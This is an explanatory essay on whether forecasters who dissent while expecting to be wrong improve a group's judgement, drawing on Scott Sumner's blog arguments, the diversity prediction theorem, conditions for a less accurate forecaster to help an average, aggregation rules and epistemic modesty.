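# Whether dissenting forecasters who expect to be wrong improve a group's political judgement

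## The argument for dissenting when you expect to be wrong

Political judgements often come from groups such as panels of forecasters, committees of intelligence analysts and professions that advise governments. Most of these groups contain a dissenter, someone whose stated view departs from the consensus (the view that most of the group, its qualified experts or a market currently supports). Dissenters usually think they are right, but a few accept that the consensus is more likely to be correct. They argue against it anyway because they think a group judges better with an independent voice in it, even a mistaken one.

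The American economist Scott Sumner made this argument bluntly in a 2016 blog post, *You can't have it both ways*. He conceded that the best available forecast was that he was wrong about an idea called monetary offset. He would keep arguing for it because he had arrived at it independently. "I'm of no use to society unless I report that view", he wrote, since otherwise he would be just a textbook.

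In the textbook account, when a government spends more or cuts taxes to revive an economy, people spend the extra money and total demand rises. Sumner (2013), in *Why the Fiscal Multiplier Is Roughly Zero*, argued that a central bank with an inflation target will tighten policy in response and cancel the effect, which is called monetary offset. In Econlib's *Monetary offset is more mainstream than you think* (2019), he wrote that leading economists largely accept the idea when interest rates are above zero. But he told a commenter in 2016 that most highly qualified economists reject it when rates are at zero.

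### Two levels of belief

Sumner holds that a sensible person believes things on two levels. One is the view you reach through your own research. The other is the view from outside, where you are one economist among many and the consensus is more likely to be right. He says that neither level outranks the other, and that the question of what he "really" believes about monetary offset has no answer. He gives his own view when he argues about how the economy works, but gives the market's forecast when he talks about where markets are heading, since nobody should care where he thinks the Dow is going.

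Sumner makes the fairly modest claim that when people as well informed as you disagree with you, the fact that a view is yours is no reason to favour it. His first wording seemed to imply that all opinions are equally good, because he wrote that there was no objective reason to rank his political views above those of any other person. David Henderson, a fellow blogger at Econlib, pointed out that this would include Stalin and Hitler, and Sumner changed the phrase to "any other similar person".

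Many of Sumner's readers disliked his two levels of belief. One commenter, Vladimir, insisted that there is only one, because a rational belief takes in everything a person knows, including what other people think. Another, Philo, said that you believe whatever you would stake serious money on, and that the rest is only an inclination to believe. The blog Nintil compared Sumner to a man who says that it is raining but that he doesn't know whether it is.

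Sumner replied that merging the two levels destroys useful information. He seems right, even if we shouldn't describe them as two beliefs. If every economist reports only a blend of their own findings and everyone else's, nobody can recover what any one of them found. In *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024), the philosopher Zach Barnett offers clearer terms. A person's inclination is the judgement they reach from the evidence on the question itself, setting aside what others have concluded, and it can conflict with their belief. On this account, Ms X believes the consensus is probably right but is inclined to think it wrong, and she does not contradict herself. How much she ought to defer is a separate and older debate about modesty.

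### Worker ants and dictators

In two posts that same week, Sumner used a comparison to explain what an inclination is good for if its owner doesn't trust it. In *You're not special* (2016), he called himself a worker ant in the vast edifice of economics. He sees his job as studying the issues and reporting what he believes. Other ants, including the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman, will report something different, and Sumner hopes society will weigh the arguments and mostly choose well.

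The second post, Econlib's *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets* (2016), drew the parallel with investors. The efficient market hypothesis holds that share prices already reflect what investors know, so almost nobody can beat the market except by luck. But if every investor believed this, nobody would research companies, and prices would stop being informative. The market needs people who form their own opinions of what shares are worth, independent of the current price. The wise ones, Sumner says, still tell their mothers to buy index funds, which hold the whole market.

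Nintil objected, in an imaginary dialogue, that someone who expects an index fund to do better has no reason to run a hedge fund, even as a public service, because the market would work just as well without him. This is a fair objection to the investor, who has money to lose, but a weaker one to the economist. As Sumner told another commenter, a bidder for an oil lease has reason to bid below his own estimate, whereas Sumner's opinions on monetary policy put none of his money at risk, so he can report exactly what he thinks. But this also means that nobody loses money by reporting nonsense.

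The argument depends on separating arguing from governing, because an error does much less harm in a blog post than in an interest rate decision. In Sumner's view, a dissenter who came to power should carry out the consensus policy. A reader of the Caplan post asked whether he would still follow the consensus if he chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a secret power to overrule his committee, and saw it about to repeat what he considered its mistakes of 2008. Sumner replied that he would, and that anything else would be irresponsible. If he heard that a lone economics blogger was to receive the power to overrule the Fed, without being told which one, he would think it a bad idea, and learning that he was the blogger should not change his mind. Similarly, in politics he wants voters to think independently rather than vote for whatever the consensus favours, while policy follows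 from their combined votes.

Dissenting in this way requires knowing what the consensus is. Sumner relies first on market prices and, where no market exists, on the most qualified experts. He thinks the economist Bryan Caplan, known for winning a long run of bets, wins by taking the side a betting market would take. Caplan (2016) disagreed in *Why I Win*. He wrote that market prices are hardly the same thing as consensus views, which he thinks tend to be "innumerate and paranoid" on interesting questions. An imaginary market wouldn't explain his record either, since he would still have to work out its price. A dissenter who says "the consensus is probably right" must likewise work out what the consensus is whenever experts, the public and markets disagree.

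### Three senses of expecting to be wrong

People who say that they expect to be wrong can mean quite different things:

- **The consensus is likelier than my view.** On this question, having considered everything, I would bet on the other side.
- **I will score worse than my colleagues.** Over many questions, I expect my forecasts to be less accurate than theirs.
- **I don't believe the case I am making.** I argue it because someone should, or because my role requires it.

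In an example of Barnett's, a team of five solves logic problems with two possible answers each and decides its answers by majority vote. Ash works out her answer, then peeks at the sheet of Violet, the team's best solver, and sees the opposite answer. Given their records, Ash should think that Violet is probably right, but Barnett argues that Ash may still do best to vote for her own answer. Her vote matters only when the other four split two against two, and in that case three people, including Ash, have separately reached her answer, against Violet and one other.

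He assumes that Violet is right 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, with independent errors. If all five vote for their own answers, the team is right about 93% of the time, compared with 90% if they all copy Violet. With these figures, though, Ash's single vote does equally well on her own answer or Violet's, because three players at 75% are worth exactly as much as Violet plus one. If Violet is right 85% of the time instead, the case works as he describes. When the two disagree, Ash should give Violet's answer about a 65% chance of being right, but in the disagreements where Ash's vote decides the result, her own answer is right about 61% of the time.

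Ash thinks the opposing view is more likely to be right and also has a worse record than the person who holds it, but one can be true without the other. When Violet, the best player on the team, disagrees with all four teammates, Barnett's original figures give a 90% chance that the four are right. She too should then expect to be wrong on that problem, although she expects the best score over the season. Conversely, an analyst with a poor record can be sure that she is right this time.

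In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher gives an example of arguing without belief. Ellie, an entomologist, agrees on balance with most of her colleagues that a certain moth's bright wings warn off predators. But hardly anyone is working on a rival theory, that the colours are signals between moths, so she takes it up, publishes in its favour and defends it against objections. Away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it. Fleisher thinks this is rational, because inquiry goes better when somebody pursues the less popular theories. Plakias goes further in *Publishing without belief* (2019), arguing that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one does not believe. A committee's devil's advocate does something similar, but on instruction.

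Sumner means that the consensus is more likely to be right than his view, not that he is a worse economist than each of his colleagues. Even if he has more expertise than the average economist, he says, all the others together are far better qualified than he is. He argues for the conclusion his own research led him to rather than playing a part, so other economists can learn from his advocacy how one informed person read the evidence. Ellie, by contrast, chose her theory because it had too few defenders. Her work on it may turn up something valuable, but her choice is no evidence that the theory is true.

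### A forecast, its score and an aggregate

Barnett's players choose between two answers. Political forecasters more often give probabilities, which changes the argument a little. A market price can serve as a probability forecast. About a week before the 2026 Super Bowl, according to The New Critic, the betting site Polymarket was selling shares that would pay a dollar if the United States acquired part of Greenland during the year. They cost 27 cents, which amounts to a forecast of 27%.

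Squared error is the square of the gap between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 27% forecast of an acquisition scores 0.07 if there isn't one and 0.53 if there is, and lower is better. The Brier score, the usual measure in forecasting research, is based on the average over many questions. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

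An aggregate is a single forecast that combines several people's forecasts, often by taking the mean. Suppose three analysts face the Greenland question (the numbers are invented). Two say 20% and 30%. The third analyst's own research points to 70%, but she knows that the other two are good, so she gives her research one third of the weight and would put the chance at 40% if she had to bet. The last column of the table shows the expected squared error if 40% is the right figure.

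| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score at a true 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Second analyst, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Dissenter, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the first two, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Mean of all three, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The dissenter expects to score worst of the three, but including her forecast still improves the group's. She could improve her own expected score by reporting 40%. The group's mean would then be 30%, with an expected score of 0.25. This is slightly worse than if she had reported 70%, because her colleagues' opinions would count twice, once in their own forecasts and again in hers.

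The gains are small and depend on her research deserving some weight. If it deserves none, and 25% was right, including her 70% worsens the group's expected score from 0.19 to 0.21. With these numbers, a plain average does better with her forecast than without it only if her view deserves more than a sixth of the weight.

### What the argument needs

Sumner never sets his case out in steps. Put formally, it needs something like this:

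1. The dissenter reached the view independently, by working through the evidence and not by copying the consensus or reacting against it.
2. The view's errors differ from the group's, so that when the consensus misses, the dissenter does not usually miss in the same direction.
3. The group weighs the view sensibly, giving it roughly the influence it deserves.
4. The group does not mistake the view for a confident forecast.

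If all four hold, the group judges better when the dissenter reports their own view than when they repeat the consensus, even though that view is probably wrong.

Any of these conditions can fail. Independence fails for the kind of person described in Econlib's *Don't be a contrarian* (2024), who hears that elites say X and goes looking for evidence of the opposite. That person's opinion depends on the consensus as completely as a copy would. Even people who never confer may make the same errors. Barnett notes that if Violet slips only on advanced problems that Ash cannot solve either, Ash should copy her. A market uses money to weigh opinions sensibly, but a profession or a cabinet has no such mechanism, and many political questions never produce a score that could guide the weighing.

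The danger of mistaking a dissent for a confident forecast depends partly on how the dissenter talks, a point Sumner returned to in a 2022 post for Econlib. He suggested that in every area of life we might give some weight *f* to our own view and the remainder, 1 – *f*, to the consensus. He gave no formula for *f*, but he borrowed a test from G. K. Chesterton, who advised never clearing away a fence until you know why someone put it there. By the same reasoning, Sumner argued, we shouldn't reject a consensus unless we can explain why its supporters hold it. He opposes the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, and allows himself that position only because he thinks he understands why most economists favour deposit insurance.

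Strictly, then, he should write that abolishing the agency is right with probability *f* and the consensus is right with probability 1 – *f*. Instead he writes that the agency should be abolished, and assumes that intelligent readers will make the adjustment themselves. Most intellectuals are arrogant, he says, so a modest one makes his argument seem weaker than it is, like a job candidate who undersells himself at an interview. Yet no intellectual should sound more confident than he is.

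It is hard to follow both pieces of advice at once. The flat sentence "abolish the FDIC" sounds more confident than *f*, and it is harmless only to readers who already know that Sumner is in the minority and discount his view accordingly. Regular readers of his blog may do that. Someone who sees the sentence quoted in a news story, or a minister who reads it in a one-page brief, has little reason to.

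## When a less accurate forecaster improves the average

In the Greenland example, the analyst with the worst expected score still improved the group's mean, as long as her research deserved more than a sixth of the weight. That threshold follows from a general condition on averages, which is easiest to derive from an identity that the American social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem.

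### The diversity prediction theorem

Page's lecture slides, *Leveraging Diversity*, state the theorem that crowd error equals average error minus predictive diversity. Crowd error is the squared error of the group's mean forecast. Average error is the mean of the members' own squared errors. Predictive diversity is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and their mean, so it measures how widely the forecasts vary, whatever the members' backgrounds.

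The proof takes a few lines. Let *t* be the true value, *x* a member's forecast and *m* the mean of all the forecasts. A member's error is the gap between her forecast and the mean plus the gap between the mean and the truth:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)²

Averaging this over all the members removes the middle term, because the gaps above the mean cancel the gaps below it. Average error therefore equals diversity plus crowd error, and subtracting diversity from both sides gives the theorem. Since diversity is never negative, the mean's squared error can't exceed the members' average squared error.

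Page illustrates it with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the English scientist Francis Galton analysed in 1907. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, which leaves a crowd error of 0.6. A typical guess was therefore off by about 54 pounds, while the mean guess was off by less than a pound.

### Two equally bad forecasts

Suppose a party wins 250 seats in an election, and three analysts had forecast 270, 280 and 290. Their mean forecast was 280, so the group's squared error is 30², or 900. A fourth analyst's forecast was 60 seats out, worse than any of the others, so she predicted either 190 or 310.

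| Forecasts | Mean | Average squared error | Predictive diversity | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270, 280, 290 | 280 | 966.67 | 66.67 | 900 |
| 270, 280, 290, 190 | 257.5 | 1,625 | 1,568.75 | 56.25 |
| 270, 280, 290, 310 | 287.5 | 1,625 | 218.75 | 1,406.25 |

The two possible newcomers are equally wrong, so each raises the average squared error by the same amount. But the forecast of 190 is far from the others, on the opposite side of the truth, and it cuts the group's error by 94%. The forecast of 310 is too high, like the others, but by more, so it increases the group's error.

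Any fourth forecast between 40 and 280 would have improved the mean, and a forecast of 160 would have brought it to exactly 250. A forecast that matched the result would have helped less than the forecast of 190, because it would have lowered the mean only to 272.5. This is no reason to hire the analyst who said 190, since we know that she helped only because we know the result. If the party had won 310 seats, her forecast would have increased the error of the mean from 30 seats to 52.5.

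### Why the theorem predicts nothing

The theorem holds for any list of numbers. If you used the analysts' house numbers as forecasts of the seat count, crowd error would still equal average error minus diversity. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether a group should seek disagreement, or whether a member who disagrees should give way. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) compares it to the Price equation in evolutionary biology, which many researchers regard as a tautology with no predictive value.

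The mean forecast is guaranteed only to have a squared error no larger than the average of the members' squared errors, so it may still do worse than most of them. If three analysts forecast 250, a fourth forecasts 450 and the true value is below 275, the mean of 300 is less accurate than three of the four forecasts. Reia and Fontanari report one case in which the mean did worse than about 85% of the individuals.

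A more damaging objection is that nobody can raise diversity while holding average error still, because both depend on the same forecasts. The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega (2023) makes this point in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a paper mainly about a separate claim, that diverse groups solve problems better than able ones. More diversity therefore doesn't always reduce the group's error, even though it is subtracted from the average error. Both newcomers in the table raise diversity, but the one who says 310 raises it by only 152 while adding 658 to the average error. In Romaniega's own example, where the true value is 0.5, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the group's squared error also rises, from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

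Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page explained the madness of crowds by saying that a large collective error requires both a large average error and small diversity. The first requirement is correct, but the second is not, because a group with high diversity can still be badly wrong if its average error is even larger. Page gets this right in *The Diversity Bonus*, where he says that picking the three most accurate students ignores half of the equation, but picking the three most diverse makes even less sense, because high diversity requires an even higher average error.

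Experiments also haven't supported the inference that more diverse groups will be more accurate. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked 105 students to guess the number of candies in a jar. They then drew 10,000 random subgroups of various sizes and compared each subgroup's diversity with its error. The correlations ran from −0.005 to 0.07, so diversity and error were almost unrelated. This result counts against the inference, but it can't contradict the theorem, which is an identity, although Nobre and Fontanari describe it as doing so. Reia and Fontanari found that economists' forecasts of American output had larger group errors when they were more diverse, as you would expect if some quarters are harder to forecast.

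A fall in diversity does not necessarily do harm either. Suppose the four analysts who said 270, 280, 290 and 190 talk it over and all adopt their mean of 257.5. Their diversity falls to zero and their average error falls to the group's error of 56.25, which does not change. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) makes this point in general terms. The group's error depends on whether the mean included the odd forecast of 190.

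### The condition for a helpful newcomer

To judge in advance whether someone will help, we need to look at her errors over many questions, together with the group's. Take a group of *n* forecasters who all have equal weight, and three quantities:

- *A* is the mean squared error of the group's own average forecast.
- *B* is the newcomer's mean squared error.
- *C* is the mean product of the two errors, the group's times hers. It is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction and negative if they tend to miss in opposite directions.

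On a question where the group's error is *g* and the newcomer's is *d*, the error of the enlarged group is (*ng* + *d*)/(*n* + 1). Squaring that and averaging over questions gives its mean squared error:

(*n*²*A* + 2*nC* + *B*) / (*n* + 1)²

The newcomer helps if this is less than *A*, which means that *n*²*A* + 2*nC* + *B* must be less than (*n*² + 2*n* + 1)*A*. The *n*²*A* terms cancel, and what remains is the condition:

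***B* < (2*n* + 1)*A* − 2*nC***

We can check the condition on the seat forecasts, treating that election as the only question. Here *n* is 3, *A* is 900 and *B* is 3,600. For the analyst who forecast 190 seats, *C* is 30 × (−60), or −1,800, so the right-hand side is 17,100 and she easily meets the condition. For the analyst who forecast 310, *C* is +1,800, so the right-hand side is −4,500 and she doesn't meet it.

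The condition also applies to a group of one. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, which Page co-wrote, applies his theorem to a person paired with a more accurate algorithm. On any question where the algorithm is closer to the truth, averaging in the person's forecast helps only if the person errs in the opposite direction, by less than three times the algorithm's error.

### Large groups

Dividing both sides of the condition by 2*n* gives

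*B*/2*n* < *A* + *A*/2*n* − *C*

As the group grows, with *A*, *B* and *C* staying about the same, the two terms divided by 2*n* shrink towards zero. The condition approaches *C* < *A*, which does not depend on *B*, the newcomer's own accuracy.

*C* is less than *A* when moving the group's forecast slightly towards hers would, on balance, bring it closer to the truth. In a group of a hundred, she can move the mean by only about a hundredth of the distance between it and her forecast. Even if her forecast wildly overshoots the truth, the mean moves so little that only the direction of the move matters.

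Her accuracy still matters indirectly, because large errors tend to produce a large *C*. If *r* is the correlation between her errors and the group's (counting a shared bias as correlation), then *C* equals *r* times the square root of *AB*. The large-group condition is that *r* must be less than the group's typical error divided by hers, where typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. If her errors are typically twice as large as the group's, she can help only if the correlation is below a half. If they are three times as large, it must be below a third. So a dissenter who expects to do worse than the consensus can improve a large group's average only if her errors are different enough from the group's, and the required difference grows as her accuracy falls.

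Suppose that each member is unbiased with error variance *v*, and that all the errors, including the newcomer's, are independent. The mean of *n* such forecasts has an expected squared error of *v*/*n*, and *C* is zero, so the condition becomes *B* < (2 + 1/*n*)*v*. In a group of ten, a newcomer improves the mean if their error variance is less than 2.1 times that of a typical member. This is consistent with the large-group result because the group's own error shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so a noisy newcomer can still make the mean worse.

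Real forecasters share news, polls and theories, so their errors seldom cancel this well. Page's slides give the expected squared error of a mean as the square of the members' average bias, plus their average variance divided by *n*, plus (*n* − 1)/*n* times the average covariance between their errors. Adding members shrinks the variance term, but does not remove the bias or the covariance. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the gains from adding professional forecasters largely ran out at between five and ten people. Beyond that point, a group needs people who make different mistakes, because adding similar forecasters will hardly change its forecast.

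### How much weight a newcomer deserves

So far the newcomer has had the same weight as everyone else. If the group could choose, the best weight to give her would be

(*A* − *C*) / (*A* + *B* − 2*C*)

and any positive weight up to twice this figure still beats leaving her out. This explains the threshold in the Greenland example. In a group of three each analyst has a third of the weight, so the third analyst improves the mean if her view deserves more than half of that, or a sixth.

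With the best weights, a newcomer could never make the group's forecast worse, since the group could always give her a weight of zero. In practice, groups have to estimate the weights from past errors, and they do it badly. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, describe the long-standing puzzle that a simple average often beats one whose weights a statistician has tried to optimise. Equal weighting is therefore a reasonable assumption, and quite possibly a reasonable practice. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* uses a less ambitious method, which measures each person's contribution relative to the group and builds the aggregate from the people whose contribution is positive. But this needs a series of questions with known answers.

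### Yes-or-no questions

In the seat example, the analyst who said 190 helped because she missed on the opposite side from her colleagues. That can't happen on a yes-or-no question, where every probability lies between the two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, and all the forecasts therefore miss on the same side. On any single question of this kind, a newcomer improves the mean only by giving the actual outcome a higher probability than the group did.

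She can still help over a series of questions. Suppose four analysts all put the chance of a coup at 10% in each of ten countries, a fifth says 60% every time, and coups occur in three of the countries. The four each have a Brier score of 0.25. The dissenter scores worse, at 0.30, and is further from the outcome than they are in seven of the ten countries. The mean of all five forecasts is 20%, which scores 0.22. Here *A* is 0.25 and *C* is only 0.15, because her errors are smaller in the countries where theirs are very large.

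This is the best case for somebody who says "I am probably wrong about this one". She can expect the consensus to be closer than she is on most questions and still be right to think that her forecasts improve the average, if the consensus is badly wrong on the rest. However, this depends on the group having underestimated the risk. If only one country had had a coup, as the four expected, her 60% forecasts would have worsened the group's score from 0.09 to 0.10, even though she would have been just as independent.

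### Other ways of measuring error

All of these results assume squared error, and averaging can lose its advantage under a different measure. Suppose the penalty is the square root of the miss, so that being 40 seats out is only 1.4 times as bad as being 20 out. The three original analysts, who were 20, 30 and 40 seats too high, get penalties of 4.47, 5.48 and 6.32, an average of 5.42. Their mean forecast, 30 seats too high, gets 5.48, so picking one of the three at random would do slightly better on average. The gap is larger when analysts disagree more. For two analysts who overshoot by 10 and 90 seats, the average penalty is 6.32 and the penalty for their mean forecast is 7.07.

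If error is measured as distance from the truth and everyone errs on the same side, the mean is exactly as far off as the average member. Averaging reduces this error only if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. The Duke researcher Jack Soll calls this bracketing in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from the university's Fuqua School of Business.

So anyone who uses the theorem in an argument about politics has to say why errors should count by their squares. Often there is a decent reason, since one very large misjudgement about a war can do more harm than several small ones. But the theorem is not a good argument for listening to other people, because an average only combines the forecasts they already have. Discussion can pass on evidence that changes everybody's forecast, so analysts would be foolish to stop talking to each other even under the square-root penalty.

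In *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes that the mean beats the average member whenever the measure of error is strictly convex, which roughly means that each additional unit of error adds more to the penalty than the one before. Squared error meets this condition, but the absolute error and its square root do not.

Pettigrew shows that the exact subtraction, in which group error equals average error minus diversity, holds for a family of measures known as Bregman divergences and for no others. Each is defined by a strictly convex curve. The divergence from *x* to *y* is the vertical gap at *x* between the curve and its tangent at *y*. The curve *x*² gives squared error. The divergence from *x* to *y* generally differs from the divergence from *y* to *x*.

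That last detail matters for the log score, a common alternative to the Brier score that grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Here the truth and the forecast change places in the formula, and the exact subtraction works only with a different kind of average. According to *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), a paper on combining machine-learning models, the subtraction holds if you average the logarithms of the probabilities. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives the matching average for each Bregman divergence. Two forecasters who say 10% and 50% have an ordinary mean of 30%, but averaging the logarithms and rescaling so that the two outcomes add up to 100% gives 25%. The ordinary mean still beats the average member under the log score, but not by an amount equal to the diversity.

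### Choosing the members of a group

The best mix of more and less accurate forecasters depends on the size of the group, according to a model in Lamberson and Page's *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (2012). The model sorts forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors covary more than those of people from different types. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large one, the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate, even if it isn't the most accurate, as Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in their account of the model in *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics*.

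An invented example shows why. Type A forecasters think alike. Each has an error variance of 100, and the covariance between any two of their errors is 60. Type B forecasters are less accurate, with an error variance of 200, but the covariance between any two of their errors is only 30. The errors of type A forecasters are uncorrelated with those of type B forecasters, and no forecaster is biased.

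| Size of group | Best mix | Its mean squared error | With the numbers of A and B swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 A, 1 B | 57.8 | 62.2 |
| 5 | 2 A, 3 B | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| 30 | 11 A, 19 B | 24.2 | 31.0 |

In a group of three, each person's own variance still matters a lot, so the better forecasters should outnumber the others. In a group of thirty, that variance has mostly averaged out, leaving the shared errors. The average of thirty type A forecasters would have a mean squared error of 61.3, which is worse than that of the mixed group of three, even though every A is individually better than any B.

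For dissenters, this suggests that group size matters more than people usually allow. An economist who departs from the consensus of a profession with thousands of members is in the large-group case, where being different counts for more than being accurate. If she sat on a committee of three, her colleagues would have better grounds for preferring someone who is good at forecasting. But in a large group, any one person's marginal contribution, the change in accuracy from adding her, is very small.

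Heidari and colleagues reach a related result under different assumptions: the two types base their predictions on separate, uncorrelated pieces of information, and the team takes a plain average. The most accurate team has the two types in inverse proportion to their squared errors. If type B's squared error is twice type A's, the best team has one B for every two As, and a team of only As is never best.

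### Errors in opposite directions

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found that the wisest crowd has judges whose errors are as negatively correlated as possible, so that when one is too high another is too low. Popular accounts of the wisdom of crowds say instead that judgements should be independent so that the errors cancel. In the paper's analysis, the best judge to add is the one who differs most from those already there. The paper compares this to an investment portfolio, where a share that rises when the others fall can be worth holding even if it performs poorly alone.

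If two unbiased judges have the same error variance *v*, the expected squared error of their average is *v*(1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore halves the squared error if *r* is zero, cuts it to a quarter if *r* is −0.5, and eliminates it if *r* is −1. But the larger the group, the less negatively correlated its members' errors can all be with each other. For three people the limit is −0.5, and for thirty it is about −0.03. A single dissenter can still err in the opposite direction from a crowd that thinks alike.

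Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that, even when judges are biased and correlated, you would have to be almost certain of picking a highly skilled one to expect that person to beat the average. They call a crowd wise if it beats a member drawn at random, where the draw can favour some members. Their conclusions assume squared error and can change under other measures.

*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015), by the same team, also allows for bias and looks for the best possible membership of a group. It shows that in large groups, diversity trades off linearly against accuracy. This is plausible given the diversity prediction theorem, in which one extra unit of diversity exactly offsets one extra unit of average error. A less accurate forecaster is therefore worth including if she adds enough diversity to offset what she adds to the average error. Her accuracy still matters,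 so a dissenter isn't worth including simply for being different.

### Medians and trimmed means

A group doesn't have to use the mean, and how it combines forecasts can matter more to a dissenter's effect than the accuracy of her forecast. In the example of the three analysts who said 270, 280 and 290, using the median reduces both the help and the harm a fourth analyst can do. The median of the three forecasts is 280, the same as their mean. If the fourth says 190, the median moves to 275 and the group's squared error falls from 900 to 625, compared with 56.25 under the mean. If she says 310, the squared error rises to 1,225, compared with 1,406.25 under the mean.

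The median also ignores how far her forecast is from the others. Any fourth forecast of 270 or below gives a median of 275, whether it is 269 or 20, so a dissenter has something like a vote for one side or the other. She can move a mean as far as she likes, which is dangerous if she is careless or dishonest. If she had mistyped her forecast as 1,900, the mean would have gone to 685 seats and the median only to 285.

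A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, so it usually excludes a dissenter's forecast. Her forecast still has a small effect, because it is dropped in place of another. With forecasts of 270, 275, 280, 285 and 290, dropping one from each end leaves a mean of 280. If a dissenter adds a forecast of 190, it is dropped instead of 270, and the trimmed mean becomes 277.5. The ordinary mean would fall to 265.

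On the coup questions, the median and the trimmed mean would both have been 10% in every country, with or without the dissenter's 60%, because the other four forecasters agreed. Anyone who argues that a group gains from her forecasts has to assume that the group combines them in a way that lets them affect the result.

Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, point out that a median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group's forecasts. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer than every forecast below it, and vice versa. In the 15,455 sets of economic forecasts they examined, the median came closer than the mean 50.4% of the time, practically a tie. The choice between them matters in the rare cases when a few extreme forecasts pull the mean a long way off. A group should therefore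 prefer the median if it expects its outliers to be mistakes, but not if it thinks its outliers know something.

Heidari and colleagues treat the mean and the median as two ends of a scale. In their model, a subgroup of *m* like-minded people has influence in proportion to *m* raised to a power. A power of 1 gives the plain mean, and as the power increases, the rule approaches the median, or majority rule. Three dissenters in a team of ten have 30% of the influence when the power is 1, about 16% when it is 2 and 1.4% when it is 5.

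They then let the team choose its new members, and assume that members dislike disagreement as well as error, a preference they call affinity bias. Under a rule close to majority voting, one more dissenter hardly improves the forecast but makes meetings noticeably less pleasant, so the team rejects her. It accepts her only if the minority is already large enough to affect the result. Smaller minorities don't grow, and the majority may even recruit more people like themselves to outweigh them.

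## Reporting your own view or deferring to the consensus

A group can combine only the forecasts that its members choose to report, whether it uses a mean, a median or some other rule. In the Greenland example, the dissenting analyst could report either the 70% that her own research pointed to or the 40% at which she would have bet.

The 70% is her independent impression, what she would believe if she gave no weight to the mere fact that others disagree. The 40% is her all-things-considered belief, which also takes into account what others believe and how reliable they are.

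An independent impression is the opinion a person holds before factoring in everyone else's. The concept seems to have started with a 2008 comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, according to *Independent impression*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. A reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for such an opinion, and the software developer Hal Finney asked readers to suggest one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the website LessWrong, proposed "independent impression". Others preferred "first impression" or "independent belief", and no consensus emerged.

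An independent impression, which is close to what Barnett calls an inclination, can still take account of what other people say. If a colleague shows the analyst a treaty clause she had missed, her impression should change, because she has now seen the clause herself, but it shouldn't change if the colleague only says "I disagree". *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a similar case, in which seeing Violet's answer prompts Ash, the logic player, to check her own working, and she finds a mistake. Ash's inclination has then changed for reasons that no longer depend on Violet.

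The line between impressions and beliefs is less sharp in practice. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether something he had looked up in an encyclopedia would count as his impression or his belief. Almost everything a political analyst knows comes from other people's polls, reporting and history books, so two analysts who read the same newspaper can each report an independent impression and still make the same mistake.

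To keep her own view separate from her all-things-considered belief, which takes the other forecasters' views into account, a forecaster has to remember what she thought before she heard from them and say which of the two she is reporting. She should normally base her decisions on the all-things-considered belief.

### The case for modesty

Epistemic modesty means judging a question partly by how reliable you are compared with others who have considered it. Gregory Lewis argued for a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks that on almost any question, your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one person equally well placed to judge.

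His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a long discussion of the same tree, Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equals, so he should say 60%. Over ten thousand such disagreements, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equals, so they should do what Oliver does. Adam may protest that the leaves are obviously oak leaves, but his 80% already reflects the leaves, so using them again would count them twice.

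Lewis compares averaging people's forecasts to averaging several readings from a bad thermometer, whose errors tend to cancel out. Political forecasters' errors cancel less well, but the symmetry argument still holds, because even if Adam and Beatrice tend to make the same mistakes, neither has a reason to favour their own answer. Lewis thinks you should defer entirely to a much better forecaster, as you would ignore a sundial if you could read an atomic clock.

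Finney had argued along similar lines in an earlier post, *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. If opinions form a symmetrical bell curve, fewer than half of people are closer to the truth than the average opinion is. Anyone with no special reason to trust themselves should therefore start from the average. The argument needs the symmetry, because a few extreme opinions can pull the mean further from the truth than most people are.

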